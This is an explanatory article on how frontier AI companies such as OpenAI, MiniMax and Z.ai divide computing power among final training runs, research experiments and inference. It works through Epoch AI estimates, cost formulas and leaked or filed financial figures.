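# How frontier AI companies divide computing power among final training runs, research experiments and inference

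## What AI companies use computing power for

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The largest in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). They all depend on computing power, or compute, from hundreds of thousands of specialized processors, called AI chips, which they own or rent from cloud providers. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, but not at the same time, so each company has to divide its compute among competing jobs. Few companies publish how they divide it.

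AI companies use computing power for research experiments, for the final training runs that produce named models, and for inference, which is running a model to generate answers. Accounts of the subject often mention only training and inference. Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research organization Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the final run as the last step of a long and expensive exploration. At OpenAI in 2024, for instance, experiments took far more compute than final training runs did. A law that counts the operations used to produce a single model, or a proposal to cap a company's compute, would therefore affect very different activities depending on which of these categories it covers.

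### From an idea to a released model

Suppose a researcher at one of these companies thinks a different mixture of training text would make the next language model better at mathematics. To test this, she trains two very small models that differ only in their mixture and compares them. Companies drop many ideas after trial runs like these.

An improvement in a tiny model can disappear in a large one. The team therefore repeats the comparison at several sizes, each using perhaps ten times as much computing power as the one before, and checks whether the results follow a trend that it can extend to full size. Researchers call the larger tests "derisking" runs because they are meant to expose faults in the recipe, software or chip cluster before the company commits its best hardware for weeks. Trial runs and derisking runs both count as experiment compute, which covers all research compute outside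 the final training runs of released models.

The data team wants more worked solutions to mathematical problems than the internet offers. It uses one of the company's existing models to generate millions of them, filters out the wrong ones and adds the rest, known as synthetic data, to the training set. The chips perform inference, just as they would for a customer, but the output goes into training and nobody outside the company sees it. This work also falls under experiment compute.

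The company may then train a full-size model and never release it, perhaps because the results disappoint, a better recipe turns up in the meantime, or the model is more valuable as a source of training data for a smaller one. Denain and Wu count unreleased models as exploration, although the chips did the same work as in any final run. Whether a run counts as exploration can therefore depend on a business decision made after the run ends, and outsiders rarely hear of that decision.

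Once the recipe is settled, the final training run begins. In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text and predicts each next fragment, while the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce the errors. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Part of it is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader, such as a set of software tests, scores the rollouts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Generating rollouts is also inference, but it is done for training.

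Denain and Wu count pre-training and post-training together as the final training run. If a company has released both a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, they count the base model's pre-training only once. They leave out models that a company trained and served directly to particular customers without a public release, reasoning that most are probably light modifications of models already counted. Rehearsals of post-training, in which a team tries out graders or mixtures of tasks, count as experiments.

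AI companies also use computing power to evaluate their models. They test partly trained versions, and before release they run the finished model on thousands of test problems and check for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. This testing is inference that serves research, and it counts as experiment compute.

On release day, the company starts serving the model, which means running it for paying customers and users of the free version. Its own engineers may already have used the model for weeks to write code and analyze experiments. This internal inference requires the same operations on the same chips as serving, but companies usually classify it as research.

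Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing separates the cost of inference for paying customers from other compute costs, but does not separate final training runs from experiments. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Compute costs appear under three headings. Cost of revenue covers inference for paying customers. Research and development combines training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude in one sum. Sales and marketing includes the share that goes to resellers and cloud partners. Tom's Hardware had to make its own estimate of the cost of free access to Claude.

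### Units, and the price of a training run

The same amount of computing power can be reported in calculations, chip-hours, dollars or electrical power. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second. A chip-hour is one hour of one chip's time, busy or idle, and is the unit cloud providers bill.

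No chip sustains its advertised peak speed on real work, since it spends part of the time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. Utilization is the share of the peak that a job achieves. With that figure and a rental price, Denain and Wu convert FLOP into dollars:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The term in brackets is the number of operations one chip completes in an hour, or 3,600 seconds. Dividing the size of the run by this number gives the chip-hours needed, and multiplying those by the price per chip-hour gives the cost.

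A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold used in some laws, would take about 94 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard of comparison. The H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% utilization, it completes about 2.97 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 1.07 × 10^18 per hour. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $190 million, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish it in 39 days.

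At half the utilization, each chip does half as much per hour, so the same number of operations costs twice as much, about $370 million. The table below varies only the utilization, keeping the run at 10^26 FLOP and the price at $2.

| Utilization | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Where the utilization figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $160 million | Top of Denain and Wu's range for pre-training |
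| 30% | 94 million | $190 million | The example above |
| 15% | 187 million | $370 million | Bottom of their range for pre-training |
| 5% | 560 million | $1.1 billion | Bottom of their main-text range for reinforcement learning |
| 1% | 2.8 billion | $5.6 billion | Bottom of their appendix range for reinforcement learning |

Chip prices add to the uncertainty. Denain and Wu assume $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and with their pre-training range for utilization, the same run would cost between roughly $120 million and $560 million. They use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain inputs and reporting the spread of the results. Their utilization figures are for the H800, which matches the H100 in peak speed but has slower memory and slower links to other chips, so a run on H100s might achieve somewhat higher utilization.

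The conversion is weakest for reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5% to 20% in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix, and do not explain the difference. Both ranges are well below the one for pre-training, because a chip that generates text piece by piece leaves much of its arithmetic capacity idle. The discrepancy hardly matters for a model trained mostly through pre-training, but it could change the estimated cost several-fold for one with a large share of reinforcement learning.

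Shares of spending differ from shares of FLOP because utilization varies between jobs. Denain and Wu note this about their own results, which are all in dollars. Experiments tend to have lower utilization than final runs because chips sit idle between jobs, some jobs crash, and researchers stop to debug. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research compute at $2 per chip-hour, with $100 million going to a final run at 30% utilization and $900 million to experiments at 15%. The final run accounts for 10% of the spending but about 18% of the operations.

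The difference can also go the other way. If that final run consisted largely of reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, while the experiments stayed at 15%, the run's share of the operations would fall below 4%. Company filings report spending in dollars, while laws measure computation in FLOP, so anyone converting between them has to assume a utilization rate, which the companies seldom publish.

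### How much compute each company has

Dollars and FLOP describe work done over a period. Describing the size of a company's fleet at a given moment requires a unit that covers different kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) expresses each fleet in H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips of each kind by the ratio of that chip's peak operations per second to the H100's. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second at peak as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

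Epoch makes this comparison at 8-bit precision, at which the H100 reaches 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second, twice its 16-bit speed. That figure belongs in the cost formula only if the developer trained the model at 8-bit precision. Using it by mistake would halve the $190 million in the example.

The best public figures for the five large American developers come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They are for the end of December 2025 and cover research, training and inference. Each central estimate is a median, and its range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

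| Developer | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chip fleet, with an estimated share for DeepMind |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its electrical power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chip fleet, with an estimated share for the laboratory |
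| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | The size of its known data centers |

The rows differ a good deal in quality. OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have disclosed its capacity over time: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts these figures to H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation, and divides the added power by what each type of chip and its server draw. As a check, Epoch also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million from the power figures.

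Anthropic's total comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI has reasons to shade the number, and Epoch allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic's spending suggests a lower total. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's bill, whereas the memo gives it roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's power. Epoch suggests that Anthropic's capacity may have arrived late in the year, or that its Trainium chips and TPUs cost less, among other explanations. Other evidence supports a higher total. Epoch estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, already held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then.

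It is hard to estimate how much of Google's and Meta's computing power goes to their AI labs. Epoch estimates Google's working fleet at about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, but Google rents much of that to outside customers and uses more for its other products. Epoch estimates DeepMind's share at 46%, with a range of 32% to 67%, and says this involves a lot of guesswork. Meta's lab also competes for chips with the systems that choose advertisements and posts for its social networks. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either may have had the most compute.

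Estimates of a company's computing power also depend on whether they include what cloud providers use to run its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's. Epoch counts this compute for Anthropic, which pays for it, but not for OpenAI, which doesn't pay for it. Epoch estimates that this choice could change either company's total by 10% to 25%.

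The five frontier labs together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at roughly 16 million H100-equivalents. Meta's and Google's other businesses use some of the rest, as do smaller developers and models for images, biology or robotics.

These totals quickly became dated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed the September 2026 edition of the estimates as current in late November, and its *Our latest work* listed no newer edition by December 4. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Part of the increase came from higher prices, since the cost of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% by May.

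H100-equivalents also measure training capacity better than serving capacity. The unit measures peak arithmetic speed, while how fast a chip generates text depends heavily on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two fleets with the same total in H100-equivalents can therefore serve different numbers of customers.

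Even so, the totals suggest how small a single training run has become compared with all the computing power a company has. At the same 30% utilization, the 10^26 FLOP run in the example would have taken a little over two days on all of OpenAI's December 2025 capacity.

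## OpenAI in 2024: most compute went to experiments

The best-known estimate of how a frontier company divides its compute covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI combined press reports of OpenAI's finances with its own estimates of what the company's released models cost to train. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, with roughly $2 billion (29%) going to inference and $5 billion to research. Of the research spending, about $4.5 billion (64% of the total) went to experiments and only about $0.5 billion (7%) to final training runs.

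These percentages use an inference cost of $2 billion, rounded up from the reported $1.8 billion. With the unrounded figure, experiments took 66% and inference 26%. The share for final runs stays small under most changes to the inputs, but the lead of experiments over inference is less robust.

### Where the totals come from

Journalists saw financial documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024. Fortune (2024), relaying the New York Times, reported that OpenAI expected $3.7 billion in revenue and a $5 billion loss for the year, and that computing power from Microsoft was its biggest cost. Two weeks later, Weinberg (2024) covered the longer-range projections for The Information in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. From this reporting, Epoch took 2024 figures of $3 billion for compute to train models, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion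 for research compute amortized over "multiple years".

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts. Epoch assumed that OpenAI amortized this research compute over two years, so the $1 billion in its 2024 accounts represented $2 billion of spending. Epoch then added the $3 billion for training to estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute.

The amortized entry is odd, because companies normally amortize things they own, and OpenAI rented nearly all its chips in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says in a note that the entry's meaning is not entirely clear. Doubling the entry also assumes that all the research compute being amortized dated from 2024. If research spending instead tripled between 2023 and 2024, as OpenAI's electrical capacity did, the $1 billion would consist of half of 2023's $0.5 billion and half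 of 2024's $1.5 billion. Research compute for 2024 would then come to $4.5 billion.

Epoch adds the training and research figures together because outsiders do not know how OpenAI separates the two. The training figure almost certainly covers more than final runs, since $3 billion would have paid for seven or eight runs the size of GPT-4.5's, and OpenAI released one model of that size in the period.

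All these sums are annual expenses, mostly cloud rent. They come from Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database, which excludes the upfront cost of building data centers. Epoch AI warns in the documentation against treating any single figure as completely reliable, so the total needs checking against other evidence.

The reported total of $6.8 billion can be checked against the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024. According to *Microsoft Goodyear*, an entry in Epoch AI's data center directory, the first building at the Arizona site where OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 runs an estimated 29,000 H100-equivalents on 40 megawatts, or about 1.4 kilowatts each. At that rate, OpenAI's capacity grew from about 145,000 H100-equivalents to 435,000 over the year. If the growth was steady,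 the average was 290,000, which gives 2.5 billion chip-hours. They would cost $5.1 billion at $2 an hour and $7.6 billion at $3, and the reported total falls within that range. The check is crude, since OpenAI still used older chips that do less work per watt and its power figure may include cooling, but it would have revealed a total that was wrong by a factor of three.

The leaked audited accounts for 2024 also show enough research and development spending to cover $5 billion of compute along with researchers' pay and data. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, puts that spending at $7.81 billion, using documents that the Financial Times verified, according to Tolomia (2026) in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*. The Decoder, summarizing The Information's report, gives projected 2024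 costs of $700 million for staff across the whole company and $500 million for data. The accounts also make a long amortization schedule less likely. American companies generally have to book research costs in the year they incur them. A four-year schedule would also imply $7 billion of research compute, leaving only $0.8 billion for all other research costs.

### What the final runs cost

One model, GPT-4.5, accounts for about four-fifths of Epoch's total for final runs. Epoch had better evidence about the size of its training cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it worked out the rent directly:

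cost in dollars = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

This method needs no assumption about utilization. Epoch gave each input a low value, which it thought the truth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high value with a 10% chance of falling short:

- The cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of the Goodyear site and a third party's estimate.
- The run lasted 90 to 165 days. Epoch thinks it probably began in May 2024 and ended in September.
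- Each chip cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, around an industry norm of about $2.

When a quantity is uncertain by some factor, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high values. The geometric means are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour. Together they give 185 million chip-hours and a cost of about $390 million.

The run would have cost $130 million if every input were at its low value and $1.19 billion if every input were at its high value. Both are unlikely, because all three errors would have to shift the cost in the same direction. If the errors are independent and log-normally distributed, there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $200 million and $750 million.

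Epoch had no comparable evidence about clusters for the other models, so it estimated a range of FLOP for each and converted them to dollars using standard assumptions about utilization and price, as in Denain and Wu's formula. The last column gives geometric midpoints, calculated with each row as one total.

| Model or group | Low estimate, FLOP | High estimate, FLOP | Midpoint, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
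| GPT-4o, the general model behind ChatGPT for most of the period | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| The o-series: o1-preview, o1, o1-mini, o3-mini and the December preview of o3 | 1% of the base models | 30% of the base models | 1.4 × 10^24 |
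| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% of GPT-4o | 100% of GPT-4o | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The o-series are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch presumes that OpenAI built them on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so it counts only the additional training. Its low estimate for that training is 1% of pre-training compute, the share that most language models used for post-training until about September 2024, according to Epoch.

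The midpoints for the models other than GPT-4.5 add up to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. That would cost about $73 million at 30% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, or about $100 million at 23% utilization and $2.12, the middle of Denain and Wu's ranges. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of $5 billion, or $480 million. Subtracting GPT-4.5's run leaves about $90 million for the other models. At 30% utilization, GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours would have yielded about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the total for the other models.

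A company pays for a training run months before it releases the model, so Epoch compared OpenAI's spending in calendar 2024 with the models OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. A count of only the models released in 2024 would have left out the year's largest run, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained in the middle of 2024 but did not release until February 2025.

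Epoch calls the rule a rough heuristic, and it can overcount or undercount OpenAI's 2024 training. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so OpenAI may have paid for part of its training in 2023. The rule also leaves out models released from April 2025 on, such as GPT-4.1, even if OpenAI trained them in 2024.

### Could final runs have taken half of research compute?

Final runs would have had to cost $2.5 billion, about five times Epoch's estimate, to account for half of the $5 billion. The table shows how much various changes affect the result.

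| Change to the estimate | Final runs | Research compute | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.48 billion | $5 billion | 10% |
| Research compute amortized over four years | $0.48 billion | $7 billion | 7% |
| Research compute not spread over years at all | $0.48 billion | $4 billion | 12% |
| The amortized entry left out entirely | $0.48 billion | $3 billion | 16% |
| GPT-4.5 trained on 29,000 chips | $0.27 billion | $5 billion | 5% |
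| GPT-4.5 cost $750 million | $0.84 billion | $5 billion | 17% |
| Every input for every model at its high value, and utilization at 15% | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | 49% |

Changing the amortization period wouldn't raise the final runs' share by much. A longer period increases research compute, so the share falls. A shorter one reduces research compute by at most $1 billion, and even leaving out the amortized entry altogether gives a share of only 16%.

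Final runs come close to half only in the last row, which assumes that every model is as large as Epoch thinks plausible, every chip-hour costs $3, and the GPT-4.5 run's cluster size and length are at their upper limits. With research compute at $4 billion, the same assumptions would put the share above 60%. If the errors are independent, they are very unlikely to all be true.

The chip count is the most important number in the estimate, and the row with 29,000 chips tests a lower value for it. Epoch's own timeline for Goodyear, updated in July 2026, has one building operating from April 2023, with about 29,000 H100-equivalents, and a second only from January 2025, which brought the total to 58,000. By that timeline, the site had fewer chips than the low estimate of 40,000 during the months when Epoch believes GPT-4.5 was in training. If OpenAI used only those chips, the midpoint cost falls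 from $390 million to $180 million.

The lower number is uncertain for two reasons. Epoch dated the second building by interpolating between satellite images, which show construction more clearly than they show when chips started work. OpenAI may also have used more than one site. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the same systems as GPT-4 and had to scale up. This is consistent with a run spread over several clusters but does not prove there was one. In any case, the correction would make final runs a smaller share of research compute, so it does not support the view that Epoch's share is too low.

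Epoch's other remarks about GPT-4.5 suggest that its figure is rough. In its article on GPT-5, Epoch uses $200 million as an illustrative cost of pre-training GPT-4.5, and in a note to the same passage it expects the total to be slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI's Grok 4 cost to train. With $90 million added for other models, final runs would be 6% of research compute if GPT-4.5 cost $200 million and 12% if it cost $500 million.

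The $5 billion is what OpenAI reportedly paid, while the $480 million is what its final runs would have cost at market rates. If Microsoft charged OpenAI more or less than the market price per chip-hour, the two amounts are not directly comparable. The Decoder also reports that Microsoft appeared to be offsetting part of OpenAI's cloud bill against its investment through credits.

Power data give another estimate of the share of compute that went to final training runs. GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours are about 7% of the 2.5 billion that OpenAI's electrical capacity implies for 2024, and the other final runs bring the total to about 9%. Epoch's dollar figures put final runs at 7% of all compute, including inference. The power-based estimate still depends on Epoch's estimate of the GPT-4.5 cluster, but not on the leaked finances or any assumption about what OpenAI paid.

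These tests would miss any final run that Epoch did not know about. The most likely omissions are models that OpenAI trained in 2024 and released after March 2025. Those models would have had to cost about $2 billion, as much as five more runs like GPT-4.5's, to bring final runs to half of research compute. Nothing OpenAI released in the spring of 2025 suggests spending on that scale.

### The uncertain size of the inference bill

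The evidence about inference is much less consistent. Epoch found $1.8 billion plausible because it implied a margin of about 50% on OpenAI's $3.7 billion of revenue, but later estimates of the margin are lower. The Decoder reports a 41% gross margin from the investor documents, which would put the cost of serving customers at about $2.2 billion. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates a 28% margin from the audited accounts, which would put the cost at $2.65 billion. Both amounts may include costs other than compute.

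A separate leak suggests that OpenAI spent twice as much on inference as Epoch estimated. According to Zitron's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, OpenAI's inference on Microsoft's cloud cost $3.77 billion in 2024. The quarterly cost rose from $547 million to $1.47 billion, so the last quarter made up 39% of the year's total. OpenAI wrote its investor documents in September, before that quarter began, so any projection of it could easily have been too low.

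Microsoft and OpenAI declined to comment on the documents, and The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue* notes that neither company has confirmed the figures. The leaked payments also look too low. Microsoft took 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so the payments imply revenue of at least $2.47 billion for 2024, well short of the $3.7 billion in the audited accounts. The payments are probably net of what Microsoft owed OpenAI for Microsoft's own sales of OpenAI's models.

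If inference did cost $3.77 billion and research compute still cost $5 billion, experiments took 52% of the total, inference 43% and final runs 5%. If the $6.8 billion total was right and only its division was wrong, research compute falls to $3 billion. Inference then took 55% of the total and experiments about 38%, so most of OpenAI's compute did not go to experiments. Even in that case, final runs took only about 16% of research compute.

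The second case is hard to reconcile with the audited research costs of $7.81 billion, since $3 billion of compute would leave nearly $5 billion for pay, data and other expenses. It seems more likely that the reported total was too low than that research compute was overstated by $2 billion. With $2.65 billion for inference, compute spending would be roughly 6% final runs, 59% experiments and 35% inference.

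An account from earlier in 2024 seems to contradict Epoch. Willison (2024) quotes The Information's explanation of its estimate of $4 billion for OpenAI's inference. The publication's source knew of a cluster that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, with the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation of chip before the H100. About 290,000 of them, more than 80%, were running ChatGPT.

An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 at 16-bit precision, so the whole cluster had about 110,000 H100-equivalents. If these were all the chips OpenAI had, only about 19,000 H100-equivalents (60,000 A100-equivalents) were not running ChatGPT and were available for all its training and research. The first building at Goodyear alone had more than that, and OpenAI was probably training GPT-4.5 at the time. The source was therefore more likely describing the servers that OpenAI used mainly for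 its products, so the 80% is weak evidence of how the company as a whole divided its computing power.

The dollar amounts are easier to reconcile. Over a year, 290,000 A100-equivalents provide 2.5 billion A100-hours, so $4 billion implies a price of about $1.57 per A100-hour. That is roughly $5 per H100-hour, well above the range that Epoch uses. At $2 per H100-hour, the same chips would cost about $1.6 billion, close to the $1.8 billion in the investor documents. Much of the apparent disagreement about OpenAI's inference in mid-2024 may therefore have come from different chip rental prices.

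Like the chip totals, Epoch's inference figure presumably leaves out the compute that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, and for its cloud customers. Epoch considers this compute significant but probably smaller than OpenAI's own inference, because OpenAI's products reportedly earned more than Microsoft's equivalents. Even if it had been as large, adding another $1.8 billion would put inference at 42% of the total and experiments at 53%. Microsoft's compute counts toward the total used to run OpenAI's models, but it was not part of the budget that OpenAI divided.

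### What the $4.5 billion contains

The $4.5 billion for experiments is the amount left after subtracting the estimated cost of final training runs from research compute spending, since nobody has counted OpenAI's experiments directly. An error in either number therefore makes this figure wrong by the same amount. If GPT-4.5 cost $300 million more than Epoch estimates, the figure for experiments is $300 million too high.

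The residual covers everything from trial runs of new ideas to evaluations, as well as OpenAI's own use of models if the company booked it under research. A large part may have gone to preparing particular products for release rather than to basic research, and the reported figures give no way to separate the two.

Unreleased models are especially hard to classify, because Epoch defines them as models that OpenAI had not released or announced by the end of March 2025. A model that OpenAI trained in late 2024 and launched the following summer counts as an experiment in this estimate, although it would count as a final run in an estimate for 2025. Better information about training dates would move some of the spending from one category to the other.

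Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Epoch asks whether the training compute of a small model should include the compute used for a larger model that generated its training data. If so, the compute for a large unreleased model used mainly to generate training data would count as final training compute for the smaller models. Epoch counts it under experiments in its estimate.

Epoch's method counts the cost of the GPT-4.5 run only for the days it occupied its cluster. Unused hours outside those days that OpenAI booked as research fall into the residual, so some of the money for "experiments" paid for idle hardware. Measured in FLOP, the share of final runs was therefore probably higher than 10%, though a large amount of reinforcement learning at low utilization would have the opposite effect. At 5% utilization, the high estimate for the o-series would cost about $200 million, compared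 with $34 million at 30%.

The estimate is also getting old. Epoch expected OpenAI's research compute to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while GPT-5, the flagship of 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If both are right, the share spent on final runs may well have fallen below 10% that year. Epoch puts OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, but no public document yet shows how the company divides it. OpenAI has filed for a stock-market listing, but Tom's Hardware reports that the filing is confidential and that chief executive Sam Altman has ruled out a listing this year.

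## Final training runs as a share of research compute at other developers

The estimate for OpenAI covers one year and is based on leaked projections. Better records exist for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax makes language models and the video generator Hailuo, and Z.ai makes the GLM language models. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

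### MiniMax and Z.ai

Neither listing document covers the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu used each company's spending over the latest twelve months available. As in the OpenAI estimate, they compared that spending with the models the company released over twelve months starting one quarter later. These are the models released in 2025 for MiniMax and from October 2024 to September 2025 for Z.ai. The table's dollar costs for final runs at the two Chinese companies are calculated from Denain and Wu's shares.

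| Company | Spending window | Research compute | Final runs | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu use one utilization rate and one chip price for all the models in each draw of their simulation, reasoning that both depend more on the market and the period than on the model. An error in either input therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction and does not average out when the costs are added up.

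Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three shares as wide, but they give a numerical range only for MiniMax without its video models. That range is 6.4% to 23.5% around a median of 12.2%, or about a factor of two each way. Varying just price and utilization independently over the ranges Denain and Wu use produces a spread of that size. The same factor gives roughly 6% to 25% for Z.ai and 11% to 46% for MiniMax, without accounting for doubts about particular models.

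The largest of those doubts concerns Hailuo 02, MiniMax's main video model. MiniMax did not disclose enough to calculate its training compute, so Denain and Wu estimated a cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more. They estimate that Hailuo 02 used about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for the year, but $18 million is more than half of the $32 million implied by their headline share. MiniMax's other models cost about $17 million, so the share could be anywhere from 16% to 48% depending on the cost of Hailuo 02 alone.

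Leaving out all the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu point out that this figure is too low, because the calculation excludes the video models' final runs but still counts the experiments that led to them.

The utilization assumed for reinforcement learning affects the estimates less, unless reinforcement learning made up a large part of the final runs. Denain and Wu give two utilization ranges for it, with midpoints that differ by a factor of about three. If reinforcement learning accounted for a tenth of Z.ai's final-run cost under the higher range, switching to the lower one would raise Z.ai's share from 12.3% to 15%. If it accounted for 30%, the share would rise to about 20%.

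Denain and Wu's total for MiniMax's research compute also looks too low. In its listing document, MiniMax reports training, fine-tuning and experimentation together as research and development, and puts its cloud spending on training at 460.8% of revenue in 2024 and 266.5% in the first nine months of 2025. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* puts 2024 revenue at $30.5 million, so training cost $141 million that year. Denain and Wu give the same amount for the twelve months to September 2025.

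Training over those twelve months must have cost more. Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO* gives revenue of $53.4 million for the first nine months of 2025, which implies about $142 million of training spending in that period. If a quarter of 2024's training spending fell in its last three months, the twelve-month total was about $178 million. Final training runs then accounted for 18% of that total, or just under 10% without Hailuo.

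Z.ai's total is probably too low as well, because it covers the fees Z.ai paid to outside computing providers but not the hardware it owns. Counting that hardware would push Z.ai's share somewhat below 12.3%. Both corrections would bring the Chinese companies closer to OpenAI.

Epoch AI relies on reporting by The Information that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. Epoch's spending categories do not separate final runs from experiments. If the share of this training spending that went to final runs was between OpenAI's and MiniMax's shares, Anthropic's final runs cost between $390 million and $930 million, but the reported figures are not detailed enough to check that assumption.

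### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a company that can learn this from its rivals should need much less. Denain and Wu call this catch-up growth. A leading company has many plausible directions to explore and has to test them at scale. A follower can read the leader's publications, hear rumors, study how the leader's model behaves, or train on text that the model generates, which is usually called distillation. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. The follower could then skip many experiments and put a larger share of its research compute into final runs.

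OpenAI spent about $9.40 on experiments for every dollar of final training. If a developer following OpenAI had the same final runs but needed only half the experiments, final runs would take 17.5% of its research compute. If it needed only a quarter of the experiments, the share would be 30%.

By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent $3.40 on experiments per dollar of final training and Z.ai spent $7.10. MiniMax fits the prediction, and there is separate reason to think it learned from a leader. Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, a larger number than it alleged for DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers. Z.ai's ratio is much closer to OpenAI's. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often calls itself Claude, which could be a sign that Z.ai also trained on a rival's output. Denain and Wu give this little weight,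 because a model can pick up the habit from AI-generated text on the web.

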